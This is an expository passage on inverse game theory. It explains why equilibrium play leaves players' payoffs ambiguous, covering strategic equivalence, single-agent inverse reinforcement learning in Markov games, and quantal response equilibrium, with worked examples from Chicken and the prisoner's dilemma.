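In all three games, defecting beats cooperating by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. The subtraction lowers the payoffs from both of a player's options equally, so it cannot affect the choice between them. But in the original game both players would be better off if both cooperated, while after subtracting 3 they are better off both defecting, so there is no longer a dilemma. After subtracting 5, the two players' payoffs are identical in every cell, so they share a goal, and the mutual defection they reach is the best outcome for both.

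Two payoff functions are strategically equivalent if they rank a player's own actions alike against every possible play by the others. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, use a slightly stricter version, in which the differences between a player's actions must also be the same size. Two payoff functions u and u′ meet this version exactly when

u′(a, b) = u(a, b) + c(b)

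for some function c of the other players' actions. Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria depend only on differences between a player's own actions, so strategically equivalent games have the same equilibria.

The looser version also allows a player's payoffs to be rescaled, since doubling them all doesn't change the ranking. Where one action is always best, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the margins by which it beats the others can also change, as long as they stay positive.

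Chicken can become a partnership in the same way. If we add 2 to each driver's payoff whenever the other goes straight, both drivers get 0 if both swerve, 1 if exactly one of them does, and −8 if they crash. Their interests now coincide completely, since both want exactly one of them to go straight. Each driver's best reply to anything the other might do is unchanged, so all three equilibria are the same as before. An observer therefore can't tell whether the drivers are rivals or partners by watching one-shot Chicken, however many rounds are played.

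Candogan and colleagues call the part of a payoff function that depends only on the others' actions its nonstrategic component. They isolate it by averaging a player's payoffs over the player's own actions for each combination of the others' actions. When column swerves, the row driver in Chicken gets 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. When column goes straight, row gets −1 or −10, an average of −5.5. Subtracting these averages leaves −0.5 and 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 and −4.5 in the second. These values preserve only the differences d₁ = −1 and d₂ = 9. The averages depend partly on how the observer lists the actions. If the observer listed "swerve left" and "swerve right" separately, 0.5 would become one third, although nothing about the driver had changed.

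The nonstrategic component accounts for four of the eight dimensions of a two-by-two game, and for one in h of the dimensions when two players have h actions each. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken places two equations on the eight payoffs, which leaves six dimensions free. Four of these are nonstrategic, and the other two are numbers, one per driver, that multiply the pair (−1, 9). The sign of each number determines whether the game is Chicken or a coordination game, and it could be inferred from other play. The size of each number is the scale of that driver's payoffs, which cannot be inferred from best replies.

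The nonstrategic component captures how much each player cares about the others' choices, so it determines whether an equilibrium is good for the players. Candogan and colleagues show that changing this component alone can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no player could do better without another doing worse. An observer who has only seen people play an equilibrium therefore cannot tell whether it is good or bad for them.

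Some conflicts cannot be removed this way. After removing the nonstrategic component, Candogan and colleagues split what is left into two parts. The potential component has the same incentives as a game in which all players share a single payoff, and the harmonic component consists of incentives that form cycles. When two players have two actions each, one can test whether a shared payoff could reproduce their incentives by going round the four cells of the table, changing one player's action at a time, and adding up what the player who moves gains or loses at each step. If the total is zero, a shared payoff can reproduce the incentives. This is true of Chicken, where the changes are +1, −9, +9 and −1, starting from both swerving. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential component, so no adjustment that depends only on the opponent's action could give its players a shared payoff.

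Strategic equivalence is also specific to one game. In a longer game, a player's action today may influence what the opponent does tomorrow, so how much the player cares about the opponent's choices matters. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats with a discount factor of 0.9, against an opponent who starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move. With the original payoffs, always cooperating is worth 3 + 2.7 + … = 30, while always defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. After subtracting 3 for each time the opponent cooperates, always cooperating is worth 0 and always defecting is worth 2 + 9 = 11. In each case, the better of these two policies is also the best policy overall. Players with these two sets of payoffs would therefore behave in opposite ways in the repeated game, even though their play in the one-shot game would be indistinguishable.

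### Finding one payoff function that fits

If the game is small and any payoff function that fits the data will do, an analyst can have a computer solve the inequalities directly. With many players, the number of payoffs becomes an obstacle. In a game with 20 players and two actions each, every player has more than a million payoffs.

However, most large games that researchers study have a compact description. In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of a few neighbours in a network. With three neighbours and two actions each, 16 numbers describe a player's payoffs, regardless of how many players the game has. In a congestion game, such as drivers choosing routes, the travel time on a road depends only on how many drivers use it.

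To use such a description, the computer must rewrite each equilibrium condition in terms of the small set of numbers without listing every combination of actions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that it can do this whenever it can quickly calculate the probability of each relevant outcome, given the player's own action. For a graphical game in which the players randomise independently, it multiplies the neighbours' probabilities. For a congestion game, it calculates the probability that a given number of other drivers use a road, adding one driver at a time. The resulting list of inequalities is short enough to solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the observer has data from several games with the same underlying payoffs, the computer adds each game's inequalities to the list.

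The guarantee is limited because a solution may explain nothing about the observed play. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude the zero payoff function by requiring the numbers that define each player's payoffs to sum to 1. But in a graphical game a constant payoff still satisfies every inequality, so an analyst has to add further requirements to exclude it.

It is more useful to measure how much ambiguity is left. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) does this efficiently for two-player games when the observer sees equilibria of several slightly different versions of one game. Its method finds the greatest distance between any two games that fit the observations. If that distance is small, any game that fits is close to the true one. For the pure equilibrium of Chicken, with payoffs known to lie between −10 and 10, two games that fit could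 differ by the full 20 in some payoffs. The method can also check whether any game that fits has a particular form, such as one in which the players' interests are directly opposed.

To prove that the problem becomes hard when the observer does not know who affects whom, Kuleshov and Schrijvers turn 3-SAT, a standard logical puzzle, into an inverse game. Each clause in the puzzle offers three statements of the form "x is true" or "x is false", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause has at least one correct statement. In the inverse game, each variable is a player who can act "true" or "false". Each clause is a separate game in which exactly one of three players is linked to an additional player, and the observer has to work out which one.

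The proof arranges the observed play so that every player must be indifferent when unlinked. It also requires each player's choice to matter in some situation, so the choice must matter when the player is linked. A player linked in two games, who acted "true" in one and "false" in the other, would have to strictly prefer each action to the other in the same situation, which no payoffs allow. Choosing links that avoid every such contradiction amounts to solving the puzzle, and no known method does this quickly in all cases. Once the links are known, finding the payoffs is easy again.

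## What single-agent inverse reinforcement learning recovers in a game

Solving the equilibrium inequalities directly works when there are few unknown payoffs. Many Markov games have too many because their states are continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. For these games, Fu and colleagues proposed simplifying the problem by applying existing single-agent methods to each player in turn, treating the other players as part of the environment. The approach is still in use, and *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists it alongside methods that model the equilibrium explicitly.

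### The reduction step by step

The single-agent reduction starts from a record of play that the observer assumes to be an equilibrium.

1. Estimate each player's policy from the record.
2. Choose one player and hold everyone else's policy fixed. The chosen player now faces a one-player problem, the induced decision problem.
3. Run inverse reinforcement learning on that problem to find a reward function that explains the player's observed policy.
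4. Repeat for every other player, and collect the learned rewards.

The second step replaces the opponents with averages. Let ν(b | s) be the probability that they take the combination of actions b in state s. The induced decision problem has transition probabilities and rewards

T̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b) and R̄(s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b).

In the version of Chicken where the drivers meet daily, a crash puts both cars in the garage for a month. If the column driver goes straight a tenth of the time, the row driver's induced problem replaces the column driver with average rewards and transition probabilities. Swerving gives an average reward of −0.1 and never leads to the garage. Going straight gives the same average reward, 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, but leads to the garage with probability 0.1.

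The reduction requires much less computation than the more obvious method, which is to guess the rewards, solve the whole game for an equilibrium, compare the result with the recorded play and adjust the guess. Each round of that method requires an equilibrium of an N-player game, which is hard to compute, and the solver might return a different equilibrium from the one in the record. The reduction solves only one-player problems, so it also works in games with several equilibria.

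### Opponents who remember or learn

The reduction relies on an exact result stated in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). If the opponents' policies are fixed and depend only on the current state, the optimal policies of the induced decision problem are exactly the player's best replies. The result extends to opponents with finite memory, provided the state of the induced problem includes what they remember.

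Leaving the opponent's memory out of the state can reverse the inferred order of the payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copies the player's previous move, a player with the original payoffs cooperates every time, so the record shows only mutual cooperation. An observer who assumes the opponent has no memory will model the opponent as always cooperating. In that induced problem, cooperating is optimal only if its payoff is at least as high as the payoff from defecting. The true payoffs against a cooperator are 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the observer gets the order wrong. If the state includes the player's previous move, the true payoffs fit the record.

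The result does not cover opponents who are still learning, because the player's decision problem then changes over time. Suppose the column driver in one-shot Chicken never goes straight in the first half of the record and goes straight 40% of the time in the second half. A row driver who adjusts at once goes straight throughout the first half and swerves throughout the second. Over the whole record, column goes straight 20% of the time and row 50% of the time. An observer who takes this for a mixed equilibrium, and who knows row's other three payoffs, will conclude that row is indifferent at 20% and therefore that row's payoff from a crash is −5, when it is actually −10.

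### What Fu and colleagues proved

Their theorems require the one-player methods to meet a condition, because a reward of zero everywhere would otherwise count as an explanation. They call this condition utility matching. Any policy that is optimal for the learned reward must earn within a small error ε of what the observed policy earns, under every reward function in the class that the observer considers. The zero reward fails this condition because it makes every policy optimal, including policies that behave nothing like the observed one.

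In any Markov game, if utility matching holds in each player's induced problem, the observed play is an equilibrium of the learned rewards to within ε. The learned reward is one of the rewards under which the observed policy must do nearly as well as the optimal one, so no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

The other main result applies to one-shot games and concerns the behaviour that the learned rewards produce. Suppose each player adopts a policy that is optimal for their own learned reward against the observed opponents. If the original play was an equilibrium under the true rewards to within δ, the new play is an equilibrium under those rewards to within 2Nε + δ. With two players, ε = 0.01 and an exact original equilibrium, no player could gain more than 0.04 under the true rewards by deviating. Since the observer doesn't know the true rewards, Fu and colleagues prove this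 for every set of rewards in the class at once, a property that Waugh and colleagues had named strong rationality.

The reason is that two policies can yield the same utility under every possible reward only if they choose each action equally often. Utility matching therefore keeps each player's new action frequencies close to the observed ones, and in a one-shot game these frequencies determine everything else, including what any player would gain by deviating. The proof swaps the players' policies one at a time, and each swap adds an error of at most ε.

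Read this way, the theorem is a guarantee about behaviour. An observer who copied the observed frequencies without inferring a reward would also satisfy it.

The condition is also hard to meet when players mix. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, any reward that makes the row driver's observed policy optimal must give swerving and going straight the same expected payoff, so always going straight is also optimal. Under a test reward of 1 for going straight and 0 for swerving, always going straight earns 1 while the observed policy earns 0.1, so ε cannot be below 0.9. If both drivers always went straight, they would crash every time. The guarantee is useful here only if the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the observed frequencies, as a method based on entropy-regularised choice can do.

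### Why the result about behaviour stops at one-shot games

Fu and colleagues note that their proof requires that players cannot influence each other's dynamics, which is always true in a one-shot game but rarely true in a Markov game. When players do influence each other's dynamics, a deviation can take the game to a state that does not appear in the recorded play.

Suppose two firms operate in separate towns, each earning 1 per step. The second firm could move permanently into the first firm's town, earning nothing during the move. The first firm would then choose at every step whether to fight, which leaves the second firm with 0, or to share the market, which gives the second firm 2. The first firm prefers to fight, so the second firm stays where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second firm's position is worth 10.

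In the recorded play, the first firm never faces a newcomer. No one enters in its induced decision problem either, so the learned reward could just as well favour sharing. A first firm that would share produces the same record and the same earnings for both firms. But the second firm would now gain by entering, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. The learned behaviour therefore matches everything the observer saw but is far from an equilibrium of the true game.

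Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that this can happen on any scale. They consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns to recommend actions by imitating an expert mediator. In their example, players who follow the learned recommendations take each action in each state exactly as often as players who follow the expert's. Yet one player's gain from disobeying grows in proportion to the length of the game, because disobeying leads to a state in which the expert's advice was never recorded.

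An algorithm that learns only from recorded equilibrium play can return policies far from equilibrium, even if it knows all the transition probabilities and has unlimited data. For any such algorithm, *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) constructs a game between two players with directly opposed interests in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ). This result covers algorithms that first infer rewards and then compute policies from them. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) relies on a similar mechanism. Whatever policy an algorithm returns for one player, the other can reach a state missing from the data by choosing an action that the equilibrium never uses, such as the second firm's move.

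In Markov games, error also comes from estimating the opponents' policies, which the observer needs to simulate the induced decision problem. If the estimated probabilities in each state are off by at most c in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any set of actions), the proof by Fu and colleagues bounds the added error in utility matching by 2r(N − 1)c/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest possible reward. For two players with r = 1, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, the bound is 2, while the most a player could earn in total is 10. This is a worst case, but it shows how quickly small errors about the opponents can accumulate in a long game.

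### What the average hides

Even where both theorems hold, the learned rewards may not resemble the true ones. The induced decision problem depends on R(s, a, b) only through its average over the opponents' actual play, and many reward functions that depend differently on the opponents' actions have the same average.

The loss is easiest to see when the opponent always takes the same action. In a one-shot game, the average is then a single row or column of the player's payoff table. Fu and colleagues describe the method as extracting a row, but for a player who chooses rows, it extracts a column. In Chicken, if the column driver always goes straight, that column contains the row driver's payoffs of −1 for swerving and −10 for going straight.

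As with a single agent, exactly optimal play shows only which entry of that line is the largest, while noisy play with a known temperature also shows the differences between the entries. A large difference may take a long time to estimate, because the worse action is rarely played. At temperature 1, a difference of 9 means that the driver goes straight about once in 8,100 meetings.

When the opponent mixes, every entry of the table contributes to the average, but the observer cannot separate the contributions. Suppose each player has two actions, the opponent chooses between theirs with equal probability, and the player chooses noisily with temperature 1. The player takes action 1 in 73.1% of rounds. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between 73.1% and 26.9%, are then 1. Under this model of choice, the log-odds equal the average advantage of action 1 over action 2, so if Δ₁ and Δ₂ are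 the advantages against the opponent's two actions,

0.5 Δ₁ + 0.5 Δ₂ = 1.

Any pair of numbers that sums to 2 fits. Three of these pairs describe quite different players.

| Δ₁, Δ₂ | What the player wants | Chance of action 1 if the opponent always plays 1 | Chance of action 1 if the opponent always plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Action 1, whatever the opponent does (dominance) | 73.1% | 73.1% |
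| 4, −2 | To match the opponent (coordination) | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| −2, 4 | To differ from the opponent (anti-coordination) | 11.9% | 98.2% |

This example strongly favors the observer, who knows the exact frequencies and the temperature and sees an opponent who uses both actions equally often. Even so, all three players behave identically against this opponent. Without the noise, the observer would know only that Δ₁ + Δ₂ is not negative.

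Recording the two players' actions in pairs doesn't help either. They choose simultaneously and independently, so the player takes action 1 equally often, in 73.1% of rounds, whether the opponent plays 1 or 2. The pairs show no reaction to the opponent that an observer could use to work out Δ₁ and Δ₂ separately.

### The general formula

Freihaut and Ramponi derived the corresponding formula for two-player Markov games with noisy choice. If μ is the player's policy, ν the opponent's and λ the temperature, then

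Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_b ν(b | s) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

This is the single-agent formula for noisy choice, with the averaged reward and averaged transitions in place of the originals. It leaves the rewards ambiguous in two ways. First, the function V is free, as it was with one agent, so potential shaping can still alter the averaged reward. Second, for each choice of V, the formula fixes only one weighted sum of rewards for each state and action. If the opponent has m actions and uses all of them, the observer can choose m − 1 of the rewards in each sum freely and solve for the last.

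In a two-player game with 10 states and 5 actions per player, each player's reward function consists of 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 numbers. The player's policy supplies 10 × 4 = 40 independent numbers, which leaves 210 free, compared with 10 for a single agent. Nearly all the additional ambiguity comes from averaging over the opponent's actions, and it grows with the number of those actions.

Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that, without further assumptions about the game, one can hope to identify only the averaged reward. Identifying it requires observations under at least two different sets of dynamics, because of V.

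A method that analysed all the players at once would face the same limit. Observed play is an equilibrium exactly when each player's policy is optimal in that player's induced decision problem, so the equilibrium conditions constrain rewards only through their averages over the opponents' actions. The single-agent reduction fills in the rest of the reward table by learning a reward that does not depend on the opponents' actions.

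This is usually false, but it has a practical benefit. The previous section described a planner who infers the stag hunt, computes an equilibrium and ends up with both hunters chasing hares. If both hunters are observed going for the stag, the reduction produces rewards under which each prefers the stag whatever the other does. If that preference is strict, the learned game has only one equilibrium, the observed one, so a planner can't pick the wrong one. But the learned game omits the problem of trust, as candidate A did.

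### Reward networks that take the opponents' actions as input

An observer can remove the restriction that the reward ignores the opponents by training a neural network reward function that takes all the players' actions as input. Such a network can represent coordination, anti-coordination and everything in between, but the observer still cannot tell from the data which of these reward functions is right.

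The training objective makes this clear. Fu and colleagues look for network parameters θ that make the observed policy πᴱ look as good as possible against the best alternative:

minimise over θ the maximum over π of R̄_θ(π) − R̄_θ(πᴱ).

Both terms are expected rewards against the observed opponents. Two networks with the same average reward therefore have the same training loss, even if their rewards differ for the opponents' individual actions. In the three-payoff example, the player could be any of the three kinds, and a noisy-choice method that fitted the 73.1% would give the same score to three networks, one for each kind.

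Which network the observer gets then depends on its starting weights, its architecture, or the penalty that keeps its outputs or weights small, rather than on the data. Suppose the observer stores the payoffs in a plain table and penalises the sum of their squares. Among all the pairs that sum to 2, the penalty selects (1, 1). More generally, for a player with two actions, the smallest advantages that produce a given average are proportional to ν(b), the frequency of each opponent action. These all have the same sign, so the procedure reports that the player has a dominant action, even if the true game is a coordination game. With a neural network, the penalty acts on weights rather than payoffs and its effect is harder to predict, but it provides no more information about the true payoffs.

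A network can do better if the observer assumes that the reward has the same form in many states, for instance that it depends only on the distance between two cars. If the opponents behave differently in different states, the record then contains several different averages of this one assumed function. The improvement comes from the assumption, so the result is only as reliable as the assumption.

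Some researchers no longer try to recover the true reward. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, treats rewards in such games as not uniquely identifiable and tests whether a learned reward is compatible with the record. A compatible reward should make the player's actual actions more likely than the alternatives, given what the player expects the others to do. The rewards of all three players in the table would pass such a test, since each player favours action 1 when expecting the opponent to mix equally.

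### Chicken and Keep-Away

Fu and colleagues ran the reduction on Chicken to show the ambiguity, using demonstrations from the equilibrium in which the row driver swerves and the column driver goes straight. They required each driver's learned reward not to depend on the other driver's action, and fixed its scale by making the absolute values in each driver's table sum to 1. The learned game was as follows, with the row driver's reward first.

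| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0.255, −0.233 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| **Row goes straight** | −0.245, −0.233 | −0.245, 0.267 |

Solving this game reproduced the demonstrated behaviour exactly, with zero regret, meaning that neither driver could gain by deviating. The method therefore fully met the theorems' standard for success.

The recovered rewards are badly wrong as a description of the drivers. Row now prefers to swerve whatever column does, column prefers to go straight whatever row does, and the observed outcome is the best possible one for both. A crash gives the column driver 0.267, the same as a win. Fu and colleagues call this a cooperative game, although neither driver's best action depends on what the other does. The other two equilibria of Chicken are no longer equilibria under these rewards.

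The sizes of the learned rewards are also uninformative. In the learned game, each driver's reward is 0.5 higher for the observed action than for the alternative. In the true game, row's reward is 9 higher for swerving, because going straight would cause a crash, while column's is only 1 higher for going straight. The demonstrations show which action each driver preferred, but the 0.5 comes from the rule about absolute values.

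Their other test of behaviour used Keep-Away, a simulated physical game in which player 1 tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push player 1 away. Each run starts from random positions and lasts 25 steps. Player 1's reward depends on its distance from the landmark. The adversary's reward is the reverse, plus a bonus that encourages it to stay close. The players obstruct each other's movements, so the result about near-equilibrium behaviour does not apply. The reward networks took the state and both players' actions as input.

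The comparison also included cloning, which predicts each player's actions from the state and learns no reward, and MA-GAIL, which trains the players' policies to produce behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. Maximum regret is an estimate of the Nash gap. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| | Maximum regret | Player 1's return | Adversary's return |
|---|---|---|---|
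| Expert | 0.011 | −3.84 | 0.045 |
| Cloning | 0.032 | −3.87 | −0.030 |
| MA-GAIL | 0.033 | −3.94 | 0.155 |
| Single-agent reduction | 0.067 | −6.50 | −0.122 |
| Random play | 41.3 | −37.5 | −4.13 |

Fu and colleagues judged the three learning methods roughly equivalent, and found it remarkable that the reduction did so well in a game its theory doesn't cover. The regret results support this judgment, since 0.067 is tiny compared with 41.3. The returns support it less, because Player 1 lost about 70% more under the reduction than under the expert policies, and its results varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.90 against 0.049.

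Low regret and a poor return are difficult to reconcile in a contest. If two players' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives a player the same value, so two pairs of policies with regrets of 0.067 and 0.011 could differ in player 1's return by at most 0.078. The observed difference is 2.66. The players' interests in Keep-Away are not exactly opposed, because the adversary receives a bonus, so the reduction may have found a different equilibrium that is worse for player 1. The true regret may also have been higher than the estimate. Fu and colleagues measured regret by continuing to optimise each policy and recording the improvement, and they acknowledge that the result depends on the quality of the optimiser. If the optimiser gets stuck, it will miss profitable deviations and the estimate will be too low.

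Neither explanation shows whether the learned rewards were right, because the experiment did not compare them with the true rewards. Cloning achieved a regret of 0.032 without learning a reward, so low regret in this game is not evidence that a method has recovered the players' rewards.

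## Assumptions about noise and payoff structure that narrow the set

Equilibrium play alone leaves most of a payoff table undetermined, so an observer who wants a narrower answer must assume more. Barbara and colleagues list the usual choices: a payoff function with few parameters, a model of players who make mistakes, or a rule such as maximum entropy for picking one candidate. Assumptions about noise or payoffs shrink the feasible set but may exclude the true payoffs, while a selection rule picks one member of the set without shrinking it.

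### Noisy choice in a game

With a single agent, noise helps because how rarely the agent takes an action indicates how much worse that action is. In a game, the opponents make mistakes too, and this changes what each player should do. A driver in Chicken who faces an erratic opponent has more reason to swerve. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) for such players. In a QRE, every player takes an action more often the higher its average payoff is against opponents who also make mistakes.

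*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) describes a player who adds a random term to each action's average payoff and takes the action with the highest total. This term might represent a slip in calculating the payoff, or a motive that the observer's model leaves out. If the terms are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(ū/λ), where ū is its average payoff and λ is the temperature. This model is the logit QRE, and its equilibria approach Nash equilibria as λ falls to zero.

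Suppose the player takes action a with probability μ(a) and the opponent takes action b with probability ν(b). Comparing action a with some reference action, labelled 1, gives

Σ_b ν(b) [u(a, b) − u(1, b)] = λ log(μ(a)/μ(1)).

For a player with m actions, there are m − 1 of these equations and m × n unknown payoffs, where n is the number of actions the opponent has. Exact equilibrium play gives the same number of conditions, but those for unused actions are inequalities, which a wide range of payoffs can satisfy. In a logit QRE, every action has positive probability, so every condition is an equation.

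Chicken at temperature 1 has a QRE in which each driver goes straight 22.4% of the time, up from 10% in the mixed Nash equilibrium. As before, let d₁ be the row driver's gain from swerving when column swerves, and d₂ the gain when column goes straight. An observer who knows the temperature can calculate that

0.776 d₁ + 0.224 d₂ = 1.24.

The true values, −1 and 9, satisfy this equation, but complete indifference does not, because an indifferent driver would go straight half the time. Doubling the true values also fails, so the payoffs can no longer be rescaled freely. But d₁ = 4 and d₂ = −8.3 also fit, and a driver with those payoffs wants to do the same as the other driver. The assumption about noise therefore rules out many payoffs but doesn't determine whether the game is Chicken or a coordination game.

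### Does noise leave only one equilibrium?

Noise can also remove the problem of multiple equilibria. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) shows that any positive amount of noise leaves exactly one QRE in weighted zero-sum polymatrix games, in which the players meet in pairs and their payoffs, suitably weighted, always sum to zero. Freihaut and Ramponi cite this paper when they write that entropy regularisation guarantees a unique equilibrium, but the result does not extend to games such as Chicken and the stag hunt.

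At temperature 1, Chicken has two more QREs besides the symmetric one. In each of them, one driver goes straight 72.7% of the time and the other 0.2%. The symmetric equilibrium is unique only when the temperature is above about 2.04. McKelvey and a colleague used Chicken when they first analysed how QREs split as noise changes, according to *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019).

*An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (Gavin, Cao and Paarporn, 2024) finds a single logit equilibrium in games like Chicken at every noise level, because it models one population whose members all use the same mixture. This excludes the two equilibria in which the two players favor different actions. Even this model gives three equilibria in coordination games when noise is low. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) has a similar result for two separate players, in which two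 extra equilibria exist only when a player's temperature (noise level) is below a threshold.

In one stag hunt, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and nothing if they choose differently. This game has one QRE at a temperature of 1 and three at 0.25. In those three, each hunter chooses stag almost always, 13% of the time and 3% of the time, respectively.

Noise can even create equilibria. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows that games with a single Nash equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma, can have several logit equilibria. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) had already found this for some games with one Nash equilibrium, and noted that the extra solutions do not correspond to any Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose defecting gains a player 10 against a cooperator but only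 0.1 against a defector. At temperature 1, both players may cooperate about 16% of the time, or one may cooperate 45% of the time and the other 1%. The player who cooperates more often has little to gain by defecting, because the other player almost always defects.

Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a condition that guarantees a single QRE and can hold in games that are not zero-sum. They put all the players' cost tables into one large matrix and require that the matrix plus its transpose have no negative eigenvalues. For two players with ordinary payoff tables, the condition holds only if the game is zero-sum. It allows other games when a player's cost also depends directly on that player's own mixture, as it might for a company whose vehicles slow each other down.

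When a game has several QREs, the equations hold at whichever one the players have reached, but predictions made from the inferred payoffs can be ambiguous. In Chicken at temperature 1, observers who have exactly the right payoffs and temperature could predict a crash in 5% of meetings or in about 0.14%, depending on which equilibrium they compute. The equations can fail if the record mixes meetings from different equilibria, because the average frequencies need not form an equilibrium themselves.

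### An unknown temperature

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the temperature, which is seldom realistic outside a simulation. Without it, the observer cannot recover the scale of the payoffs, as with a single agent, because a player with small payoffs and little noise can behave exactly like one with larger payoffs and more noise.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, first estimate the ratio of payoffs to temperature, then separate the two by assuming that the payoff parameters have a known overall size, for instance that their squares sum to 1. The scale of the estimated temperature therefore depends on this assumption. In one of their simulations, the true size was 5 and the true temperature 2. By their formula, an observer who assumed a size of 1 would estimate the temperature at 0.4 and every payoff parameter at a fifth of its true value, but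 the ratios between the parameters would still be right. When Virk and colleagues varied the assumed size from a tenth to ten times the true size, the error in these ratios stayed low.

Payoffs divided by temperature are enough to predict how the same players will behave in a new game with the same amount of noise. The scale of the payoffs matters if the noise changes. Haile and colleagues cite several experiments in which the best-fitting noise level changed as players gained experience. An observer who knows only these ratios cannot tell whether a player who has become more consistent is making fewer mistakes or cares more about the outcome.

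### A noise distribution chosen to fit

The exponential formula comes from one particular distribution of the random terms. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) notes that choice theorists adopted this distribution because it makes the calculation easy, and never derived it from more basic principles. The choice of distribution matters most for rare actions. If a driver goes straight once in 8,100 meetings, the logit model at temperature 1 implies an average loss of 9 from going straight. If the random terms are normally distributed with the same variance, the implied loss is about 6.6.

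The ambiguity is far worse if the observer assumes no particular distribution for the noise. Haile and colleagues prove that, in any game, any pattern of play that gives every action positive probability is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) for some distribution of the noise. This remains true if the noise terms must be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution with mean zero.

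Their construction for two actions can make disastrous play in Chicken a QRE. Suppose the random term for swerving is uniform between −50 and 50. The term for going straight is 10 higher, unless that would put it above 50, in which case it drops by 100 to the bottom of the range. Each term on its own is then uniform between −50 and 50, but the term for going straight is 10 higher than the term for swerving in 90% of draws and 90 lower in the other 10%.

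Suppose each driver goes straight 90% of the time. Swerving is better by 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 9 = 8 on average, but the extra 10 outweighs this advantage in 90% of draws. Each driver therefore goes straight 90% of the time, as supposed, and they crash in 81% of meetings. This is an exact QRE of a game in which both drivers strongly prefer to avoid a crash.

Haile and colleagues conclude that data from a single game contain no information about the players' payoffs unless the observer restricts the noise further, because without tighter restrictions any payoffs could produce the observed behaviour.

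Fixing the distribution solves that problem, but the observer still cannot tell from the data whether the chosen distribution is correct. Given any known distribution of the usual kind and any observed frequencies, some set of average payoffs reproduces those frequencies, a result that Haile and colleagues attribute to Steven Berry. An observer who leaves the payoffs free will therefore always fit the data from one game perfectly, with the logit formula or any other.

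*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) responded to an early version of this criticism with a less demanding model. It drops the random terms and places conditions directly on the choice probabilities, mainly that a player takes actions with higher average payoffs more often, and takes an action more often if its average payoff rises while the others stay the same. The crashing drivers violate the first condition, since they usually take the worse action. That condition lets the observer rank a player's actions by average payoff, from the most frequent to the least. In Chicken it gives 0.776 d₁ + 0.224 d₂ > 0, which is a safer conclusion than the equation but a much weaker one.

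Researchers can test assumptions about noise by comparing several games. The simplest test is whether players choose an action more often when its advantage rises. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a general version that needs no formula for the noise and applies it to laboratory data. Such tests require known payoffs. Experimenters set the payoffs themselves, but in an inverse problem the observer is trying to infer them.

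Evidence collected by Haile and colleagues suggests that noise measured in the laboratory may not be a reliable guide to noise elsewhere. Most studies estimate a new noise parameter for each version of an experiment. One study formally tested whether a single distribution could fit all versions and rejected that hypothesis, and others found that the noise needed to explain the choices varied with the size of the payoffs.

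### Zero-sum games with few parameters

Restricting the payoffs also reduces the ambiguity, because it leaves fewer unknowns. An auction is an extreme case, since the rules are public and a bidder's value for the item may be the only unknown. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes logit noise at a known temperature and adds two restrictions on the payoffs. One player's gain is always the other's loss, and every payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the outcome, with unknown weights.

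If the game is assumed to be zero-sum, both players' behaviour gives information about the same payoff table. One player's behaviour gives m − 1 equations and the other's gives n − 1, for a total of m + n − 2 equations in the d weights. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique exactly when d of these equations are independent, which is impossible if d exceeds m + n − 2. When the condition fails, their method estimates the whole set of weights that fit. If each player has ten actions, the 18 equations cannot determine 100 unrelated payoffs, but they may determine up to 18 weights.

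Assuming the game is zero-sum also removes an ambiguity that no amount of play could resolve. The observer can no longer add an amount to one player's payoff whenever the other takes some action, because the other player would lose that amount by taking the action and would have a reason to behave differently. But this result depends on assuming from the start that the players are rivals.

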